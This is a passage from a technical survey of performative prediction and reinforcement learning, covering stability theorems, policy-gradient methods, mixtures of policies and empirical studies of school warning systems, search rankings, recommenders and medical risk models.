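sum over s and a of d(s, a) × r(s, a),

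where r(s, a) is the reward. The frequencies have to be consistent with the environment, so the visits to each state must equal the visits that start there plus the discounted visits that arrive from other steps:

sum over a of d(s, a) = ρ(s) + γ × sum over s′ and a of d(s′, a) × P(s′, a, s).

Here ρ(s) is the probability of starting in s, and P(s′, a, s) is the probability of moving from s′ to s after action a. Dividing d(s, a) by the sum of d(s, ·) over all actions gives the policy's probability of choosing a in s.

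Averaging the visit frequencies of two optimal policies gives another optimal policy, but averaging their action probabilities may not. Suppose two roads into town are equally fast. One optimal policy always takes the north road and would drive into a ditch on the south road, which it never uses. Another optimal policy does the reverse. Averaging their action probabilities gives a policy that uses both roads and sometimes ends up in a ditch on either. Averaging their visit frequencies gives a policy that uses both roads and drives well on each, because the frequencies for each road come only from the policy that uses it. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem requires averages of optimal solutions to be optimal, so Mandal and colleagues apply it to visit frequencies. They prove that a stable policy exists whenever the rewards and transitions have finite sensitivity to those frequencies.

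Retraining may still miss that policy. The value is linear in the frequencies, so a slight change in the environment can move the best solution from one extreme to another, as happened earlier with a linear loss. Mandal and colleagues therefore subtract a *regularizer*,

(λ/2) × sum over s and a of d(s, a)²,

which penalizes policies that concentrate their visits on a few states and actions. The penalized value is strongly concave, so the best solution moves only a little when the rewards change a little.

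Even then, the earlier contraction argument doesn't carry over directly, because the set of possible frequencies changes from round to round. While drivers expect the car to let them in, they cut in at eight junctions out of ten, whatever the car does that day. After they learn that it never yields, they cut in at two out of ten, and the old frequencies are no longer possible. Mandal and colleagues avoid this problem by working with the dual problem, which assigns each state a multiplier that penalizes violations of its consistency equation. The multipliers can be any numbers in any environment, so the set of possible values stays the same between rounds. They prove that retraining brings different sets of multipliers closer together, then translate the result back into visit frequencies.

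Retraining is guaranteed to converge to a stable solution of the penalized problem if

λ > 12S^{3/2}(2ε_r + 5Sε_p)/(1 − γ)⁴,

where ε_r and ε_p are the sensitivities of the rewards and the transitions. If μ is the right-hand side divided by λ, the frequencies are within a distance δ of the stable ones after 2 ln(2/(δ(1 − γ)))/(1 − μ) rounds.

With 10 states, a discount factor of 0.9 and both sensitivities at 0.01, the required λ is about 2 million. If there are four actions and no reward exceeds 1, the total reward is at most 10 while the penalty is at least 2.5 million, so the learner would spread its visits as evenly as it could and almost ignore the rewards. Mandal and colleagues show that the penalized solution approaches a stable policy of the original problem, and an optimal one, as the sensitivities go to zero. But their bound on how far it is from stable grows in proportion to 1/(1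 − γ)⁶, which is a million when γ is 0.9.

They also prove convergence for a learner that takes a single gradient step per round, and for one that has only a sample of trajectories. Sampling is harder here than in prediction because the data come from the deployed policy's behaviour. A car that always lets drivers in collects no data on what happens when it doesn't. The proof for samples therefore assumes that the deployed policy takes every action the next policy will use, and takes it often enough.

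### The grid-world experiments

Mandal and colleagues tested retraining in a grid world, a simple simulated map of cells. A learner steers a figure from a start cell to a goal, and a group of followers can overrule its choice of direction by majority vote. The penalty is 0.01 for each step, 0.5 for stepping on a dangerous cell, and 0.05 for overruling the learner. Each follower has a slightly different map and works out when to intervene given the learner's policy. A parameter β determines how sharply the followers' joint behaviour changes when the learner's policy changes.

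With λ fixed at 1, retraining converged when the followers responded smoothly but not when β was 200. With β fixed at 10, it converged only if λ was large enough, and larger values made it converge faster. The theorem guarantees convergence at a λ of 1 only if the followers hardly respond at all, so its condition is very conservative, like the earlier one for credit scoring. Single gradient steps also worked if they were small, but large steps made the policy diverge. When the learner had only sampled trajectories, it ended up near the stable policy, and more trajectories brought it closer.

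Most of these plots show how much the policy changes from one round to the next, but a policy that has stopped changing may still earn little reward.

### Slow responses, large state spaces and several learners

Later work relaxed parts of the model but still aimed for stability. Chen and Huang (2025) summarize several extensions in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*. In one, by Ben Rank and colleagues, the environment adjusts gradually to each new policy, as it would if drivers needed months to learn how a car behaves. Their learner converges faster by combining data from several deployments. In another, Vasilis Pollatos and colleagues find a policy that is approximately stable even if someone has corrupted part of the data.

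The original bounds grow with the number of states, which makes them useless for problems like driving, where the state includes the position of everything around the car. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) assumes instead that a limited set of features describes each state and action, and that rewards and transitions are linear in those features. The penalized value is then no longer strongly concave, but the paper uses a different proof to show that retraining still converges to a stable policy, with a bound that depends on the number of features.

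In *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games*, Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues (2025) consider several learners whose joint behaviour changes the environment. They study potential games, in which a single function gives the amount any player gains by changing its policy. They prove that a stable equilibrium exists if the environment isn't too sensitive to the learners' policies. If each learner follows its own gradient, the learners come within some error of a stable equilibrium at some point in training, and that error depends on how strongly the environment responds.

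### The part of the gradient that retraining leaves out

Policy-gradient methods, which are among the most widely used in reinforcement learning, adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that raises its value fastest. An ordinary policy gradient treats the environment as fixed. For the car, whose average delay is (0.2 + 0.6c)(1.5 − 0.5c), the full slope with respect to c has two parts:

−0.5(0.2 + 0.6c) + 0.6(1.5 − 0.5c).

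The first part is the time the car saves by letting in more of the drivers who cut in, and the second is the time it loses because more drivers cut in. If the car lets everyone in, so that c = 1, the two parts are −0.4 and +0.6. An ordinary gradient contains only the first part, so following it keeps the car letting everyone in. The full slope is +0.2, so the car should let in fewer drivers, and this remains true down to c = 0.

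Basu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Policy Gradient*, extend the standard gradient formula to any policy-dependent environment whose response is smooth. Written out, the slope of a policy's value is the average, over the trajectories it produces, of

sum over t of γᵗ × [A(s, a) × ∇log π(a | s) + ∇r(s, a) + γV(s′) × ∇log P(s′ | s, a)],

where s, a and s′ are the state, action and next state at step t, and ∇ means the slope with respect to the policy's parameters. The advantage A(s, a) is how much better action a is than the policy's average action in that state, and V(s′) is the value of continuing from the next state. The first term is the ordinary policy gradient. The other two count how the policy changes the rewards and where its actions lead.

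(The theorem as printed multiplies the last term by A(s, a) instead of γV(s′). That would make the term average to zero, because a change in the probabilities of the next states always sums to zero. The algorithm avoids the problem by using the rewards actually collected afterwards, which do depend on the next state.)

Basu and colleagues also split a policy's shortfall in a way that parallels the earlier division into learning and steering. If π* is optimal and π is the current policy, the shortfall is

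[V(π, π*) − V(π, π)] + [V(π*, π*) − V(π, π*)].

Suppose π always lets drivers in and π* never does. Switching to π* while drivers still expect π adds 0.4 minutes of delay per junction. Once they adapt, the delay falls by 0.9 minutes, for a net saving of 0.5 minutes. Retraining evaluates π* only against drivers who still expect π, so it never makes the switch.

Following the full gradient can also fail. If the delay from keeping going were 2 minutes instead of 1.5, the two parts of the slope at c = 1 would be −0.8 and +0.6. A small step away from letting everyone in would then lengthen the delay, even though never letting anyone in would halve it, from 0.8 minutes to 0.4. A method that follows the gradient therefore needs some assumption that rules out such local optima.

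### Two methods that aim for the optimum

The full gradient depends on how the environment would respond to a changed policy, which the learner usually doesn't know. Chen and Huang's October 2025 method estimates the gradient without this knowledge, using a derivative-free search like the one described earlier for predictive models. The learner deploys two versions of its policy, altered slightly in opposite random directions, and compares their values. It averages the differences over many directions to estimate the full gradient. In each state, the learner then shifts some probability toward the action with the highest estimated gradient, while keeping every action's probability above a small minimum.

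They reward randomness in the policy with an entropy term, again weighted by λ. Their proof assumes that rewards and transitions respond smoothly and that every policy visits every state reasonably often. It also requires the entropy term to outweigh the environment's response, and if the transitions respond too strongly, no λ is large enough to satisfy this condition. When the condition holds, any policy at which the full slope offers no improvement is optimal for the objective with the entropy term. The number of policy evaluations grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε⁴, where ε here is the permitted error, so halving the error takes about 16 times as many evaluations.

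Chen and Huang's experiment has 5 states and 4 actions, and the reward for an action equals the probability with which the policy takes it. If the learner starts by choosing uniformly at random, every action has a reward of 0.25. Since the rewards are equal, retraining never changes this policy, which is therefore stable. A policy that always took the same action would get a reward of 1 per step. Their method leaves the starting policy and reaches a much better one.

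The theorem doesn't explain this success, because its condition rules out policies like the starting one, where the full slope is zero but the policy isn't optimal. The slope is zero there because all actions are symmetrical. The method still leaves this policy because each update moves 1% of the way toward a nearly deterministic policy, however small the estimated slope. It also needed about 800,000 trials, since each of the 401 updates tested 2,000 altered policies. These took under two hours on a laptop, but a company couldn't deploy 800,000 versions of a car and wait for drivers to get used to each one.

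Basu and colleagues' algorithm, from December 2025, uses their gradient formula directly. It needs far fewer trial policies but requires a model of how rewards and transitions change with the policy. They prove that the number of updates needed grows in proportion to

SA²/(ε²(1 − γ)³),

but that some error remains however long the algorithm runs. In general this error is proportional to the environment's sensitivity, and it grows with 1/(1 − γ)² and with how much more often the optimal policy visits some situations than the learner does. For one special family of environments they reduce it to R/(1 − γ), where all rewards lie between −R and R. If R is 1 and γ is 0.9, that is an error of 10 on a scale that runs from −10 to 10. The guarantee is therefore much weaker than the paper's claim of convergence to optimal policies suggests.

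The experimental results are more encouraging. In a grid world like Mandal and colleagues', over 1,000 updates and 20 random seeds, the algorithm raised the policy's value from about 0 to about 18, or to about 11 with an entropy term. Repeated retraining stayed near 0, and Rank and colleagues' method for gradual change improved little. Retraining was by far the most stable method, with changes between rounds below 10⁻¹⁴, while the new algorithm's policies kept changing throughout. Basu and colleagues say that the grid world is the only benchmark available for this kind of algorithm, so nobody yet knows how well the results carry over to larger problems.

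### Mixtures of policies

Stability is harder to guarantee when an environment responds abruptly. Farina and Perdomo showed that randomizing over predictive models gives stability for any distribution map. Mandal's *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026), a purely theoretical paper, shows that randomizing over policies does not always give stability.

Suppose a robot has to cross ten bridges in a row and can choose the left or the right bridge each time. Either all the left bridges hold and all the right ones collapse, or the reverse. The environment responds to the policy drawn from the mixture by picking whichever arrangement is worse for it. No policy then crosses all ten bridges more than about once in a thousand attempts, and the best it can do is choose at random each time. A rival that always went left would succeed whenever the left bridges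 held, and one that always went right would succeed the rest of the time. Against any mixture, one of these rivals therefore succeeds at least half the time. (Mandal used the AI model Fable 5 to generate the general version of this example.)

Mandal calls a mixture *globally* stable if no fixed policy would do better in the environments the mixture produces. This is Farina and Perdomo's definition, and no mixture in the bridge example comes close to meeting it. *Local* stability is weaker. It also compares the mixture with a rival policy's choices in each state, but it weights the states by how often the deployed policies visit them, not how often the rival would, and it assumes that the robot continues with its deployed policy afterwards. In an even mixture of two policies, one slightly more likely to go left at each bridge and the other slightly more likely to go right, left is safe half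 the time at any one bridge. Changing the choice at that bridge alone therefore gains almost nothing, whereas the rival succeeds by making the same choice at all ten.

Local stability needs no assumption about the environment. Mandal's algorithm runs a separate learner in each state, which shifts probability toward actions with higher values and shifts it faster in states the policy visits often. After T deployments, an even mixture of all the policies has a local gap of at most

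(1/(1 − γ)²) × √(S ln A/(2T)).

With 10 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.9, it takes about 69,000 deployments to guarantee a gap of 1, which is a tenth of the highest possible value.

For global stability, Mandal assumes that the transition probabilities always stay within a distance ε_P of some fixed reference. They can change abruptly within that range, and the rewards can respond in any way. A similar algorithm, which ignores how often the policy visits each state, then reduces the global gap to a floor of γε_P/(1 − γ)³. At a discount factor of 0.9, even an ε_P of 0.01 gives a floor of 9, when the highest possible value is 10.

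Mandal calls a floor proportional to ε_P unavoidable, but the proof covers only learners with limited data. With 20 actions and an ε_P of 0.01, the proof applies up to about 8,300 trajectories and shows that a gap of about 0.011 can remain. The bridge example shows that some gap can remain even with unlimited data, though for small ε_P the proven gap is proportional to ε_P². The true floor could therefore be far below 9.

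With several learners, local stability still needs no assumptions. Global stability can fail even in an ordinary two-player game with fixed rules, because the second player can choose which bridges hold, in place of the environment. Mandal recovers an approximate form of global stability for potential games whose potential changes smoothly with the deployed policies.

### Learning while the environment reacts

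In most of this work, the learner deploys a policy, lets the environment settle and only then computes the next policy. Newcomb-like decision processes can be used to study an agent that learns from each action while the environment reacts to its current policy. The two frameworks describe the same kind of environment. Mandal and colleagues write that Newcomb-like decision processes lack a notion of equilibrium, but ratifiable policies provide one. A policy that is ratifiable in every state is also performatively stable, because in a fixed environment a policy is optimal if no change of action in any state would improve it.

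Bell and colleagues studied value-based learners, which estimate the value of each action from experience and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. They proved that if such a learner settles on a policy and its estimates become accurate, the policy must be ratifiable, since otherwise the learner would find a better action and move toward it. It therefore learns to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which earns 5 in the small-stakes version instead of the 10 it could have had. In Death in Damascus, only an even split between the cities is ratifiable. A learner that always picks the better-looking city, apart from occasional exploration, never splits its choices evenly, so it never settles. A *softmax* learner, which gives every action some probability and favours the better-looking ones more strongly as time passes, can learn to randomize. In simulations of the version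 in which dying in Aleppo is less bad, it reliably found the ratifiable mixture if its preferences strengthened slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also constructed a problem with three actions in which the only ratifiable policy is an even mixture, and proved that the softmax learner almost surely never converges there, because it moves away from that mixture whenever it gets close.

A learner can avoid this by estimating the value of whole policies instead of single actions. In Newcomb's problem, it would learn to take one box. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such learners converge to the policy with the highest evidential expected utility among those they consider. The number of policies makes this approach difficult. Even with only 10 states and 4 actions, there are over a million deterministic policies, and the learner has to follow each one long enough for the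 environment to respond to it.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents another way of evaluating whole policies. An ordinary Bayesian agent gives each hypothesis about its environment a probability and averages over them. An infra-Bayesian agent can also leave some hypotheses without probabilities. It scores each policy by its expected reward under whichever of these hypotheses is worst for that policy, then picks the policy with the highest score. This method is meant for environments too complicated for any of the agent's hypotheses to be exactly right, such as those containing other agents that predict its behaviour.

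In experiments from May 2026, their agent had lower worst-case regret than classical reinforcement learners under this kind of uncertainty, and it chose the optimal policy in Newcomb's problem. The Newcomb result doesn't show that worst-case reasoning helps, since any agent that compares whole policies and knows how the predictor works will take one box. The implementation handles only problems without states, so it hasn't yet been tested in an environment like the car's, where the policy changes which situations arise.

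## How large the effects are in deployed systems

A real bank doesn't know how strongly its borrowers respond to its forecasts, and its ordinary records cover only the model it deployed. Learning more of the distribution map requires comparing similar people who received different predictions.

Researchers can measure a model's effect by assigning predictions or rankings at random, or by comparing people just above and just below a cutoff, who are nearly identical but get different treatment. They can also compare outcomes before and after a change of model, but the difference will include the effects of anything else that changed at the time, such as the economy.

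Even a good comparison covers only a few models, whereas the convergence theorem requires an upper bound on how strongly people respond to *any* change in the model. Measurements can therefore show that the response is too strong for the theorem to apply, but not that it is weak enough without further assumptions about its form.

### A school warning system

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction ran a system that estimated each middle-school student's probability of finishing high school on time. The system added a margin of about three percentage points to the estimate and labelled the student high-risk if the result was below 78.5%. About 11% of students received this label. The department advised schools to help these students first, but according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), it did not prescribe how schools should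 act on the scores or systematically record what they did.

Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, compared students just on either side of the cutoffs:

| Change of label | Estimated change in on-time graduation | 95% confidence interval | Students compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate risk to high risk | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 | 1,888 |
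| Low risk to moderate risk | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 | 2,746 |

Both intervals include zero, so the labels may have had no effect. If they had one, it was probably self-defeating, which is the purpose of a warning system. An effect as large as the best estimate for the high-risk label would matter to a school, since it roughly equals the difference in graduation rates between Wisconsin schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles.

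Simply comparing the scores with later outcomes would have suggested a much larger effect. Among white students with an actual graduation rate of 80%, the typical score was about 35%. Successful interventions could produce this gap, but so could a badly calibrated model. A five-point effect explains little of it, unless the label helped students well below the cutoff far more than those near it.

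Any effect of the label is a jump at a cutoff, so no finite sensitivity describes it and the convergence theorem doesn't apply. Suppose the estimate of 4.8 points is right, the scores are accurate, and one group of students would graduate 73% of the time without the high-risk label and 77.8% of the time with it. A forecast of 73% triggers the label, so 77.8% graduate, but a forecast of 77.8% doesn't trigger it, so 73% graduate. Retraining would alternate between the two forecasts without settling. But each forecast is off by only 4.8 points, which adds 0.002 to a squared error of at least 0.17. The doctors' cutoff in the earlier example produced the same kind of cycle with the worst possible loss, because their treatment always worked. Farina and Perdomo's result on mixtures allows jumps of any size, but Wisconsin would gain little from randomizing over models because a jump this small barely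 affects accuracy.

The comparison is also weak evidence about how a different system would perform. If the department had raised the cutoff until half of all students were labelled high-risk, counsellors would have had less time for each of them. Randomizing whole schools comes closer to measuring the effect of deployment. Perdomo and colleagues describe a federal trial with 73 schools and about 38,000 students, in which roughly half the schools adopted an early warning system. After a year, chronic absence had fallen slightly in those schools, but researchers found no effect on suspensions or low grades.

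Better predictions might not have helped much either. Perdomo and colleagues argue that Wisconsin could have targeted help just as well using only school and district characteristics, without individual scores.

### How far a ranking moves its users

In *Performative Power*, Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner proposed a measure of a firm's influence over the people who use its service. For each change the firm could make to its algorithm, they take the average distance between what users do now and what they would do after the change. Performative power is the largest of these averages. It depends on which changes and which behaviour one considers, and the average for any single change is a lower bound on it.

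Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a simple model of strategic users in which a monopoly has the most power and two firms that offer perfect substitutes have none. They compare this to price competition, in which two sellers of identical goods are enough to eliminate profits.

In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured performative power in online search. They recruited 85 people to install a browser extension that randomly chose, for each new search, whether and how to rearrange the results. Over five months it recorded about 57,000 clicks, nearly all of them on Google. The top result normally received 43% of clicks. Swapping it with the second result cut its share to 24%, and swapping it with the third cut its share by 27 points. Google's performative power over these users' clicks on the top result was therefore at least 0.27.

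The effect is self-fulfilling, because a result gets more clicks when Google places it higher. In every arrangement tested, the first result received the most clicks on average. An engine that ranked results by raw clicks would therefore tend to keep whichever result it had put first. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe all the rankings as close to performatively stable. The convergence theorem can't apply to an engine that ranks by raw clicks, because the theorem guarantees a single stable model.

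The arrangements weren't equally good, however. Google's usual top result drew more clicks in first place than the second or third result did when the extension moved either of them there. Detecting this difference requires data from more than one arrangement. Search engines can also correct click data for position, so a real search engine doesn't have to keep its first ranking.

These numbers matter in competition law. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service over rivals in search results, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. When the experiment combined a one-place demotion with advertisements and shopping boxes above the results, the top result lost 66% of its clicks. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues use this figure in a thought experiment about a rival shopping site. Suppose 80% of the site's search visitors come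 from Google, 70% of those arrive when it ranks first or second, and the average loss from a demotion is 80% of the measured 66%. Google could then divert

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66 ≈ 30%

of the site's search traffic.

The participants were people the researchers knew or contacted, but the Commission had reported a similar effect in Britain for a two-place demotion. A more basic limit is that the experiment randomized the order of results separately for each search. If Google demoted good results permanently, users might learn to scroll further, as other drivers learned to exploit the careful car once a whole fleet drove that way.

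Rankings can also change what people feel. During the 2024 American election campaign, researchers reordered the X feeds of 1,256 users, according to The Decoder's *study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. Reducing hostile and antidemocratic content made users feel less negative toward the opposing party, and increasing it made them feel more negative. The shift was about as large as the usual nationwide change over three years. The experiment measured influence on users but not how X's own algorithm would have learned from it, so it doesn't establish whether the full loop is self-fulfilling.

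A platform can have power over one kind of behaviour but not another. Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay hid Amazon's own brands from shoppers on its site (*Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice*, 2025). The shoppers switched to similar products, but they did not search more and were no more likely to shop elsewhere.

### A sleep campaign that kept people awake

To find out whether a recommender learns from behaviour it has caused, researchers need to keep collecting data after an intervention ends. Luo, Yao and Zhang did this in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), on a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users. In 2022 the platform asked celebrities to record clips telling viewers it was late and they should go to sleep. For about a week, it slightly raised these clips in the rankings between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen 10% of users.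 Each user could receive at most one boosted clip.

Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. About 18% of the first group saw a reminder, compared with 2% of the second. During the campaign, the first group's late-night use was 14.75% higher than the second group's, and its total use was 2.2% higher. Eight weeks after the campaign week, its late-night use was still 3.6% higher.

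Their explanation is that the recommender had underestimated some users' interest in celebrities. It rarely showed them such videos, so it got little evidence of the error. The campaign produced that evidence, and later updates changed the feeds. Over the next eight weeks, games' share of recommendations was 3.9% larger than in the other group, and books' share was 2.4% smaller. Categories that had tended to appear alongside celebrity content gained the most.

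If this is right, the old recommender resembled Sargent's government, whose beliefs matched what it observed but were wrong about policies it hadn't tried. The recommender's policy was stable but didn't maximize viewing, and one unusual week was enough to change it. The feedback is self-fulfilling because showing a kind of video produces the views that justify showing more of it.

Luo and colleagues saw the feeds change but did not observe the recommender's updates. Users also played a larger share of the videos recommended to them in almost every category. Better recommendations would have this effect, but so would a new habit of watching late at night that the recommender merely followed. In the basic distribution map, the data depend only on the current model, so the map can explain a lasting effect only through a change in the recommender. If the users themselves had changed, explaining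 the effect would require a version of the theory in which the data also depend on earlier models.

The experiment used only one size of boost, so it can't show whether the response is smooth. In Luo and colleagues' model, the platform changes its policy only when the strength of the new evidence passes a threshold. Ordinary retraining theorems assume that every update moves to the best fit, so they wouldn't apply to such a platform even if its users responded smoothly.

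Simulations can follow the feedback loop for longer, but they depend on assumptions about how people respond. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) uses Amazon data to simulate shoppers and recommenders influencing each other. In the simulation, individual shoppers bought a wider variety of products, while total demand became concentrated on a few popular items.

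### Medical models that look accurate because they do harm

A medical risk model's predictions can be self-fulfilling or self-defeating, depending on how doctors respond to them. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives an example of each. If a model predicts that a patient will die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. If a model predicts that a patient will soon be readmitted to hospital, follow-up care may prevent the readmission.

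*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* examines theoretically when a model can harm patients and still look accurate after deployment. Made-up figures show how this happens. Suppose a model divides patients into two equal groups, and the hospital decides how to treat the high-risk group. The last column gives a standard measure of discrimination, the chance that the model ranks a patient who dies above one who survives, counting ties as half.

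| Care for the high-risk group | Deaths, high-risk group | Deaths, low-risk group | Deaths overall | Correct rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as for everyone else | 40% | 20% | 30% | 62% |
| Hospital withholds intensive care | 70% | 20% | 45% | 75% |
| Hospital provides extra care | 20% | 20% | 20% | 50% |

Withholding care kills 15 more patients per hundred and makes the model look better. Extra care saves 10 per hundred but makes the model appear no better than chance. A hospital that monitored only discrimination (how well the model ranks patients by risk) would keep using the model to withhold care, and might discard it if extra care were saving lives. To find out whether the model is helping or harming patients, the hospital needs to compare deaths with and without it, preferably by randomizing which patients or wards use it.

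As in the earlier doctors example, outcomes jump if everyone acts at the same risk score and change gradually if people use different cutoffs. The results for mixtures cover both cases.

### Changing people and learning from them

The more a model's predictions change people's outcomes, the less useful later data are for estimating what would happen without those predictions. In Wisconsin, for example, the department trained new models each year on the five most recent cohorts with known graduation results. The eighth-grade model for 2020–21 was trained on students who were in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16, and earlier versions had already scored at least the last three of those cohorts. If a high-risk label raised the graduation rate by five percentage points, a model trained on labelled students would underestimate similar students' dropout rate without help by about the same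 amount.

Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, turn this trade-off into bounds on *generalization*, which means how well a model does on people outside its training data. They consider an institution that retrains on the same sample of people while they respond to its predictions, then applies the model to a population that hasn't responded. With the earth mover's distance, the part of the error bound caused by the responses is proportional to

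s × (1 + r + r² + … + rᵏ⁻¹), where r = ε(1 + L).

Here, s is the largest share of the sample that changes in any round, k is the number of rounds, and L limits how far the best-fitting model moves per unit of change in the data. In ordinary statistics, a large enough sample makes the error bound as small as one likes, but here the part of the bound that depends on s doesn't shrink as the sample grows unless s also shrinks.

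For the bank, L is 1 and ε is 0.4, so r is 0.8 and the sum never exceeds 5. If ε were 0.6, retraining would still converge, but r would be 1.2 and the sum would exceed 25 after ten rounds. So convergence doesn't guarantee that the final model suits people who never responded to it.

The problem can be worse if the wider population also responds to the model. In the worst case, people in the sample behave as the model predicts and everyone else does the opposite, so the model performs best on the sample when its results there are most misleading.

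Rodemann and colleagues illustrate the bounds with German employment records. Of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 had at least one recorded feature change within 14 days. Treating these changes as responses to a model's predictions, they calculate with 95% confidence that the model's error on new people would exceed its training error by at most 0.3. Of that 0.3, 0.29 comes from the responses and 0.01 from sampling. The bound is loose, because error is measured as logarithmic loss and always predicting 50% would give a loss of 0.69. They also simulate a job centre that sends between 1% and 50% of jobseekers to training that always works, and the bound rises with the share sent.

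Neither calculation measures a real performative effect. The records don't show that predictions caused the changes, and a rising upper bound doesn't prove that the actual error rises. The trade-off also applies to only one kind of learning. An institution that wants to know how people respond has to change something, as the video platform did by accident. Rodemann and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the model that was fitted before anyone responded, and using the later data to estimate how many people in the wider population will respond to it.
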